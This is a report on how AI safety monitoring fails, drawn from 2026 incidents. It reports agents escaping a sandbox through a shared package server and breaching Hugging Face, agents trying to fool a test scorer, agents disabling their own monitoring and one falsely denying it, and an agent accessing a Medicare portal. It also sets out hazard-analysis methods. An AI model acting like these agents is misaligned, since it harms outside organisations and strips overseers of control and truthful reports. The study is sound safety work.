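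More money would help with computing power, storage and staff, but it would help much less when several firms hold different parts of the evidence. A developer can read the model's activations but may not know what the customer's software did with the output. The payments company has the tool records and database logs. If another firm hosts the package server, only that firm knows how close the server was to failing. Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information needed for monitoring.

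The firms also have reasons not to combine their information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a supplier may have promised to keep its business customers' information private. Disclosure can reveal trade secrets or expose a firm to lawsuits, and workshop participants complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents. For the package server, though, the load readings that the monitor needs contain no customer data, and a contract could require the host to supply them.

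## OpenAI's July 2026 incident and the monitors that were not running

In July 2026, OpenAI ran the models, the cybersecurity test and the package server that the agents used, so no contract or trade secret kept it from putting the evidence together. Even so, it learned only on 20 July, nine days after the breach began, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published the two fullest accounts of what went wrong, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

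### How OpenAI set up the test

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Because agents often need extra software, the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted itself using software from JFrog. The server had internet access so that it could download packages.

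OpenAI ran the test without several safeguards that it uses in its products. It left its classifiers off because they would have blocked the dangerous work the test was supposed to measure, and the company wanted to know the most its models could do. It also ran without the usual instructions to stay within bounds and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

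About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. A persistent agent with an impossible task tends to look for another way to succeed, and the package server was one of the few things these agents could reach.

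### From the first message to the connection

The right-hand column below lists what people or security tools noticed at the time, according to OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file | No report that anyone did |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet despite the restrictions | Around this time, one internal team saw message activity and forbidden internet access |
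| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the server and scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable | Monitoring raised an alert, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 6–8 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online and resumed the tests; agents regained internet access and began exchanging messages again | No report that anyone did |
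| 11–13 July | Agents breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

The incident grew quickly after the rebuild. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

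Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again, this time to ask it to cancel Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them while responding to the breach. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

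The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the breach. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's package server.

### Reasoning monitors attached to other work

Before the incident, OpenAI ran monitors that read its agents' written reasoning on many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI writes of ExploitGym, "These monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

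OpenAI had attached its monitors first to the work it considered riskiest, reasoning that such work can combine advanced models with tools, sensitive systems and networks. The ExploitGym runs seem to fit that description fairly well, since they used a highly capable model with tools, in sandboxes connected to a shared server. OpenAI may have ranked the runs lower because it trusted the sandbox, but it hasn't said so.

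The reason for turning off the classifiers is that blocking an attack changes the result of the test. That reason doesn't apply to these monitors, which read the agent's reasoning and alert staff, and so affect the result only if someone stops the run. OpenAI didn't draw this distinction in its first account, a statement of 21 July. It said that it had intentionally left off its new safeguards for long-running models, which include a monitor, because it was testing cyber capabilities (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was describing the missing monitors as a gap in coverage.

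A reviewer would have found plenty of evidence of the attack in what the agents wrote. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and then weighed this against its goal. Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. In OpenAI's later replay, its strengthened monitor raised an alert at a point more than a day before the breach.

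### The package server as plumbing

OpenAI seems to have treated the package server as supporting equipment that needed no attention while it worked. Its July statement described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages. This description covers the server's intended use but omits what else an agent could do with a server that was connected to the internet and also used by thousands of other agents.

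The server was partly a safety measure. OpenAI had set it up so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public package sites directly, which reduced their exposure to the internet and made the work more reliable. A reviewer could easily have counted it as a safeguard and not examined it further. But it was also a hazard even before any agent misbehaved, because it was a shared dependency that connected the sandboxes to one another. Many research workloads used the same credential for it, and Wijk and colleagues note that the software isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

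In the technical report, OpenAI accepts that blocking direct internet access isn't enough when a workload can reach shared services that have internet access. On 20 July it cut the test environment off from the server, and it later removed the server from that environment. A hazard inventory might have prompted the same decision earlier if it had recorded who else used each service inside the boundary and what the service was connected to. Shared services can also fail without any misconduct.

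### A repair that left the cause in place

The server became unavailable late on 4 July. The immediate cause was overload, but OpenAI's responders looked further and by the next day had found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then closed the known weakness in the rebuilt server, and OpenAI reported it to JFrog.

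The repair of the compromised server was quick and seems to have been competent, but the intruder was OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI restarted on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By that afternoon they were leaving one another messages. The responders had closed one route, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to look for another.

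Less than 12 hours after the rebuilt server came online, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. This was a small sign that the problem would return, because agents had been using the old server to get out. Someone who didn't know that could easily have blamed a misconfigured program.

Rebuilding the server also erased the old messages, but the model kept what it had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the server to communicate and to reach the internet, and training had reinforced some of this behaviour. The company thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

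A safety case focused on theft and sabotage would normally exclude an outage, but this outage had the same cause as the breach. A team that considered only when service would return would have discarded evidence about loss of control.

### Warnings that did not reach the responders

Some people at OpenAI knew about the message board before the outage. In late May, a team saw an agent using it, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced the network scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

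Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to the outage did not know about the message board or its significance. The June warning makes this especially hard to explain. The team that saw the activity in May may not have known whom to tell, or may not have thought of it as a security matter. But in June, people whose job was to respond to incidents already had the information. OpenAI's summary post mentions the May observation but not the June alert, which appears only in the technical report.

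Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

People had already detected the activity, so a better detector wouldn't have solved this problem. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Such rules might have changed the outcome in June, because OpenAI would have had 14 days to investigate before the breach. Stopping that one run would probably not have been enough, since agents in other runs had found similar routes.

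### Which link was zero

OpenAI had two kinds of monitoring that could have caught the breach, and they failed at different points in the coverage chain.

| Link | Reasoning monitors | Network and identity monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | No | Yes, at least partly |
| Recorded | Yes, for most of the activity | Partly |
| In a class the monitor looks for | Probably | Yes for network scans and unusual identity activity; unclear for messages between agents |
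| Flagged | Nothing was running to flag it | No reported alert for the breach itself, only for related activity |
| In time | No | The June alert came 14 days before the breach, the 19 July alert six days after it ended |

P(monitored) was zero for the reasoning monitors, so neither better recall nor faster alerts would have helped. A company-wide average might barely have reflected this, because the zero applied to a single workload. The records were good. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts included slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, although the ones the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

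Even a poor monitor would probably have raised an alert if OpenAI had attached it. Suppose it had only a 1% chance of flagging any one of the 700 agents that took part in the attack. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one alert would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

The agents shared methods and reasoned alike, so a monitor that missed one might well have missed many, and the true figure would be lower. Still, a running monitor has many chances to detect an incident that involves hundreds of agents over several days.

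It is less clear which link failed in May and June, when the agents first learned to use the server in this way. OpenAI was monitoring many of its frontier training runs by then, but it hasn't said whether these included the runs that produced the research model. If they didn't, no monitor covered those runs, and the first link was zero again. If they did, the monitors either weren't designed to detect this behaviour or missed it, and extending them to more work wouldn't fix either problem.

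The chain ends with a timely alert, so it does not account for how people respond. Network monitoring produced a timely alert on 27 June, and staff correctly identified much of what had caused it, but the run continued. To find the share of harm that monitoring prevents, a company has to multiply coverage by the share of timely alerts on which people act effectively. The hypothetical company with 1,000 harmful events a year received timely alerts for 330 of them. If its staff acted effectively on half of those alerts, they would stop 165 events.

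Speed matters after an alert too. On 19 July the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### What the company's own account can establish

OpenAI's account is most credible where the company admits a fault or where someone else has matching records. It had little reason to falsely claim that the monitors were not running or to make up the advice of 27 June. Hugging Face detected the intrusion separately, and the stolen credentials matched. The transcripts and messages that Wijk and colleagues examined also support the account of what the agents did in July.

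None of the four failures has been independently checked in this way. Wijk and colleagues, a team of two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the May warning, and nearly all the data the team reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The team didn't see the company's report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to get through the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and might have misled them.

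OpenAI has changed its interpretation of the incident more than its list of events, so early explanations of incidents like this deserve less trust than the timestamps. In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August post described both motives.

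Hindsight also affects the search for similar incidents. OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs after improving its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in July. On 28 July the company said it had found nothing else as severe, although agents had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts during other tests. Such a search is good at finding similar behaviour, so the result is some evidence that no similar breach was as severe, but much weaker evidence about harms that look different.

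Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Whether the advice of 27 June was unreasonable depends partly on how many similar alerts the on-call staff handled that month and how many turned out to be harmless. Stopping a run for every alert would have been very disruptive if there were 200 and only this one mattered, but letting this run continue is much harder to defend if there were only three. OpenAI could publish both counts without revealing anything about how the agents got out.

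## Side effects through shared services, suppliers and monitoring equipment

The package server in OpenAI's July incident linked agents that were supposed to be isolated. Other supporting equipment can also spread harm, often without an attack. Published cases from December 2024 to November 2026 show five routes by which harm spreads: shared infrastructure that changes a model's behaviour, monitoring equipment that overloads what it measures, monitoring that agents can switch off, suppliers that several companies depend on, and agents' effects on outside organisations.

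### Infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the worse answers to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for one version, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

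A misconfiguration on 25 August corrupted some of the text. An answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for chips. The bug could exclude the most likely next word from the model's options. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and it also hid the compiler bug. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed that problem's cause, which exposed the compiler bug.

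Anthropic checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error, sees the program fail and corrects it still passes a test of the finished program, but the user experiences a slower and more erratic assistant.

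Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average score falls by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. The test would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation. If 16% of requests were affected, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and 1,000 questions would probably reveal it, but only if the test requests were routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

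User reports were better evidence than the benchmarks, but they contradicted each other. Once a request had reached the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted, while others saw normal performance. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Because three bugs produced different symptoms, the complaints looked like random variation.

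Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary. Anthropic's privacy rules also protect users by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers couldn't examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September. On 2 September, engineers reversed the change that had corrupted text. On 4 September, they reversed the change that had exposed the compiler bug for one model. They did the same for another model on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints were consistent with the same bug. Anthropic's public status record,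 *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that staff had identified the causes.

A monitor built to detect theft or sabotage would have had little to flag, because these bugs only caused agents to make more mistakes. If the monitor's reviewing model ran on the same servers, it might also have made more mistakes.

### A telemetry service that took OpenAI offline

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services slowed badly or stopped, and full recovery took more than four hours. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the cause was a new telemetry service, software that collects measurements from other systems. OpenAI had introduced it to make its services more reliable.

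OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters, groups of computers managed by software called Kubernetes. In each cluster, a data plane does the work of answering users and a control plane administers the machines. The two are meant to operate largely independently. But services find one another's addresses through a directory system called DNS, which at OpenAI depended on the control plane. The failure spread in six steps:

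1. The telemetry service made every computer in a cluster send demanding requests to the control plane. The larger the cluster, the more work each request required.
2. Thousands of computers did this at once, and the control plane failed in most of the large clusters.
3. DNS could no longer look up addresses, but each computer had stored recent ones, so services kept working for a while.
4. Because the damage was still mostly hidden, the rollout continued to other clusters.
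5. The stored addresses expired over the next 20 minutes. Services lost contact with one another, and the new lookups put still more load on the control plane.
6. To remove the telemetry service, engineers needed the control plane, which was too overloaded to let them in.

OpenAI had tested the service on a cluster the day before and seen no problem, probably because the load grows faster than the number of computers. If each of n computers sends a request that takes work proportional to n, the total load is proportional to n². A cluster of 5,000 computers would then face 10,000 times the load of a test cluster of 50, with only 100 times as many computers. OpenAI had checked how much processing power and memory the service would use, but not the load it would put on the control plane.

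Alerts went out at 3:13 p.m., three minutes before customers were affected, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. The rollout still reached the last clusters at 3:20. Engineers simultaneously tried to shrink the clusters, block new requests to the control planes and give the control planes more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

The alerts came early, but the fault had already blocked the normal means of repair. OpenAI planned to give engineers emergency access that works even when a control plane is overloaded, and to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane. It also planned slower rollouts with better checks on the clusters themselves. Pausing the rollout for more than 20 minutes after the first few large clusters would probably have exposed the fault before it spread to the rest.

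A runtime monitor for agents could cause similar trouble, because it has to run wherever the agents do. If the payments company's harness holds every action until the monitor clears it, an overloaded monitor stops every agent. The company may learn little from a trial with 20 agents about what happens with 2,000.

### Monitoring that agents can switch off

In October 2026, two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened the monitoring around their own work. The most detailed account of the agents' instructions is in a Japanese news report, Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

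On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol to turn staff feedback from Slack into evaluation tasks. The work stopped because the monitor couldn't save the reasons for its findings, so the researcher asked the agent to fix the problem and run the job again. The agent gave the repair to a subagent, a second agent working under its direction. The subagent at first planned to keep the security alerts, and *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech report from SMARTmania, says it had called switching them off unsafe. The main agent overruled it, taking an instruction not to send messages as a reason to disable the alerts. The monitor kept running and storing its findings but no longer alerted anyone.

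On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a program's monitoring while adapting the program to match a reference version that had none. Another agent had warned it not to disable the monitor, even temporarily. The program's tests no longer showed that anything was missing, and the first agent's closing report did not mention the change. When the programmer asked that agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

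OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. Neither reached the company's highest severity level, so no system stopped the work automatically. The public learned of them on 20 October.

Measures of coverage might not have revealed the damage from the change of 3 October. A count of monitored workloads would still have included this one, and the monitor's recall might have been as good as before, but no alert would have reached a person in time. The change of 6 October would have removed the monitor from the program altogether. An operator could detect both failures by planting a harmless test event every hour and having a separate system page someone if the alert doesn't arrive. This test wouldn't depend on the agent's own report, which was false in the second case.

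SMARTmania reports that monitoring of Codex is hard to disable because it runs in the service that handles requests to the model, which the agent can't reach. Monitoring is easier to remove from evaluations, since OpenAI doesn't require it there for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna. If some evaluations are allowed to run without a monitor, a missing monitor in another may not look like a fault.

OpenAI hasn't determined why the agents did this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company saying that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one possible cause is what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish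 its task. The company is building tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

The instructions lend some support to the innocent explanation, since a ban on messages and a reference version without a monitor could both have led the agents to weaken the safeguards. The overruled subagent and the false denial make that explanation less convincing, because both agents had been considering the safeguards when they weakened them. Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring* notes that the findings don't establish that either agent meant to deceive anyone or escape oversight. Clearer instructions and a locked setting might be enough if the agents were merely overzealous, but if they tend to avoid monitoring, they may look for other ways to do it.

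OpenAI has updated auto-review to detect and block attempts to turn monitoring off, which should help with changes like these two. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also mentions agents launching software with monitoring already off, which the update wouldn't cover by itself.

### Suppliers that fail together

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed at about the same time. Each company has frequent outages, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to be down at once.

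The companies gave separate explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI said an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, disrupted some services for about three and a half hours. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time, and it deployed a fix at 8:17. Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue, and the effects ended by 9:16. Grok's problems began more than an hour before ChatGPT's, according to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*.

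SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so at least one other organisation seems to have depended on the Memphis centre. But nobody has confirmed that the three failures had a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they were a coincidence or shared an unseen dependency.

If each service had 24 two-hour outages a year, starting at random times, all three would be down together by coincidence about once in 460 years. If the outages all fell within the same 2,000 working hours, perhaps because engineers make most of their changes then, this would happen about once in 24 years. The overlap is therefore some evidence of a common cause, but how strong that evidence is depends heavily on when outages usually happen. OpenAI's explanation is evidence against a common cause, at least for ChatGPT.

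The failure that day at Cursor, an AI coding tool that uses models from several providers, is easier to explain. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says Cursor attributed it to the failures of Grok and Claude. A Cursor customer could have lost service because of a problem at a data centre run by a company it had no contract with.

These outages were easy to detect. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about failed services, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT alone. The outages would have been harder to manage for an operator whose agent and monitor had the same supplier. Safety engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that disables several components that were supposed to back each other up.

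Suppose the payments company's agent malfunctions during 1% of the hours in a year, and its monitor fails during 1%. If the failures are independent, both happen together for

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 ≈ 0.9 hours a year

Now suppose half of each component's bad hours come from faults at a supplier they share, so those hours coincide. The agent and the monitor then fail together for about 44 hours a year, although each is as reliable as before. Measuring each one separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

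If the supplier goes down completely, the agent usually stops too, which limits the harm, though it may leave a database half changed or a large job running unwatched. Partial failures are more dangerous. A fault like those at Anthropic could make an agent more error-prone while also making the reviewing model worse at spotting errors. The agent might also switch automatically to a backup supplier while the monitor, which has no backup, goes down. If the system is set to fail open, the agent would then carry on unmonitored.

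An operator can reduce this risk by running the monitor on another company's model, storing its logs elsewhere and sending its alerts through a channel that the agent doesn't use. The operator then has to give confidential traces to another firm, and the monitor may still not be independent of the agent. A company that had put its agent on Claude and its monitor on ChatGPT could have lost both on 3 September. Before relying on two suppliers, an operator would need to know which data centres, cloud services and network providers each uses, and suppliers may be unwilling to disclose that.

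### Harm to outside organisations

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gathering data on Australian medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

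Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. All the dates are Australian.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accessed the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI found the case while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs | 54 |
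| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident | 92 |

A better monitor could have shortened the first 54 days, but not necessarily the next 29, when OpenAI knew of the access but hadn't told the agency. OpenAI then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the wait for OpenAI's notification. He also said the investigation would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

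Services Australia couldn't search OpenAI's traces, and it had no reason to suspect that an AI agent was involved. An organisation in that position depends on the developer to warn it unless its own security tools detect the intrusion.

The case wasn't isolated. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report, says that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. The company's review is due to take several months. OpenAI has also found a flaw in how it interpreted alerts. When an agent's requests reached an outside service but didn't return the information it was looking for, the company sometimes treated the attempt as a failure. Judging an attempt by whether the agent succeeded overlooks possible effects on the organisation running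 the service.

Even after a correct alert, a run can have outside effects until someone stops it. OpenAI's monitor flagged the September case within 15 minutes, but Mediafax reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

Outsiders sometimes have enough evidence to find a case themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Anyone monitoring the number of edits would have noticed the increase. A moderator noticed the activity in June, but the researchers didn't publish their report until September. The Next Web's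 *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* says that OpenAI already knew of the incident and had declined to disclose it.

### What the cases share

These cases had very different causes, but most began with ordinary work. Engineers rebalanced traffic, improved their measurements or repaired old code, and agents carried out coding and research tasks. The evidence that exposed the harm often came from a source other than the monitor.

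| Case | First sign | Time until the first sign | Time from then to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's routing error | Users' complaints | Days at most, though staff couldn't yet distinguish them from normal feedback | About a month |
| Telemetry overload | Automated alerts | At most 22 minutes after the rollout began | Nearly four and a half hours |
| Alerts off or monitor removed | Detection by OpenAI | Less than a day | Not published |
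| Outages of 3 September | Status checks and users' complaints | Probably minutes | From about half an hour to three and a half hours |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's review of old runs | 54 days | 34 days |

Monitors that look for misconduct could in principle have flagged the October changes and the Medicare access, because in both cases an agent did something it shouldn't have. They could not have flagged Anthropic's bugs, the telemetry overload or the September outages, because no agent misbehaved. Other kinds of monitoring, such as the alerts on OpenAI's clusters, covered part of that gap. Hazard analysis of the whole system could list such routes to harm in advance.

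The table also suggests that faster detection would have helped much less with the telemetry overload, where almost all the lost time came after the alert, than with the Medicare portal, where more than half came before anyone knew about the problem.

### Which cases become public

A published account exists only if someone noticed the event and someone decided to publish it. For any kind of harm, the expected number of reports is

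reports = events × P(noticed) × P(published | noticed)

The cases in the table are good evidence that these five routes exist, but very weak evidence of how often harm follows each one, because some failures are more likely to be noticed and published than others. Suppose a company has 10 complete outages in a year and 300 episodes in which its models give worse answers. Everyone notices the outages, and the company publishes accounts of nine. Staff notice only 30 of the episodes of worse answers and publish accounts of three. Readers would see three times as many reports of outages, although the episodes of worse answers were 30 times as common.

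Whether a company publishes an incident depends partly on the kind of harm. An outage is hard to hide from customers, so companies usually acknowledge it on a status page. For misaligned behaviour, OpenAI began following written rules in September, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI warns against using its reports to judge how often misalignment occurs. The framework covers models that misbehave, so an overloaded server or a degraded answer would normally fall outside it.

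Publication is also largely voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover them, and he wants legislators to extend those laws to all companies. Until they do, a developer that publishes many incidents may look less safe than one that publishes none, even if it is only searching harder or disclosing more.

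Delays in finding and reporting incidents also distort the published record. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from October 2025 that OpenAI made public only in September 2026, and says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened. The most recent months therefore look better than they were. The delays also look shorter than they are, because the record can't yet include cases that nobody has found. If OpenAI took as long to find an intrusion from late November 2026 as it did with the Medicare portal, it wouldn't learn of it until mid-January 2027.

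## Methods for building a hazard inventory

People usually list threats by thinking of bad acts they already know, such as theft or sabotage. Such a list would not normally include failures caused by engineers rebalancing traffic or installing a measurement tool, because those engineers aren't attacking anything. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts but described no systematic method of finding hazards.

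In hazard analysis, analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable, then search the whole system, including its people, for states that could lead to them. This helps most when a loss can occur without anyone doing anything wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a day when rental cars halted Washington state's car ferries. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and tow trucks had to remove the cars. Every device worked as designed and there was no thief, so a list of threats to the ferries would probably not have included this hazard.

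A small invented system can show how the main methods work. An engineer at a payments company gives a coding agent a task. The agent writes code and uses a build server, which forty teams share, to compile and test it. The server also releases finished code to the live payments system. A monitor reads the agent's trace and can pause the session and page an on-call responder, who can stop the session or let it resume.

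### Losses and hazards

The first of STPA's four steps is to define the losses and hazards. A loss involves something that a stakeholder values, so the analysts list the stakeholders and what each has at stake. Shoppers want correct charges and private data, other teams want their working time protected, and outside organisations want no interference with their systems. The company therefore defines four losses: leaked customer data, failed or incorrect payments, lost working time for other teams, and damage to outsiders. If the company excludes a loss, Leveson and Thomas say it should record the exclusion.

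The analysts then draw the system boundary around whatever the company can influence. The designers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind. Similarly, the payments company can decide what its agents do during an outage at its model supplier, even though it can't prevent the outage.

The analysts start with four hazards, each linked to the losses it could cause:

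- An agent works with no monitor attached (all four losses).
- The build server has no room for urgent work (payments go wrong, teams lose time).
- Code that no engineer has approved runs in the live payments system (payments go wrong, data leaks).
- Customer data is somewhere that people with no need for it can read it (data leaks).

Each hazard describes a state of the system, not the fault behind it. "The log collector crashes" is a cause, and listing it this early could distract the analysts from other causes of the same state. "An agent is running" isn't a hazard either, because the company wants its agents to run. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard should specify what unsafe means. They also suggest combining hazards if the list grows beyond about ten.

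*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to a generic coding agent inside an AI company. One of the eight hazards it lists is that safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy, which is a broader version of the missing monitor.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "every working agent has a monitor attached". A second constraint covers cases where prevention fails: "if an agent works without a monitor, someone finds out within an hour and stops it". The company needs both, because a missing monitor can't alert anyone that it is missing.

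### The control structure

The second step is to model who or what directs each part of the system. A controller is a person or program that gives commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses its actions based on its process model, which is whatever it currently takes to be true.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
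| Engineer | Agent | Set a task, attach the monitor, approve code, end the session | Closing message and code changes |
| Agent | Build server | Start or cancel a build | Test results |
| Monitor | Agent | Pause the session | Trace |
| On-call responder | Agent and monitor | Stop or resume a session, change alert rules | Alerts |

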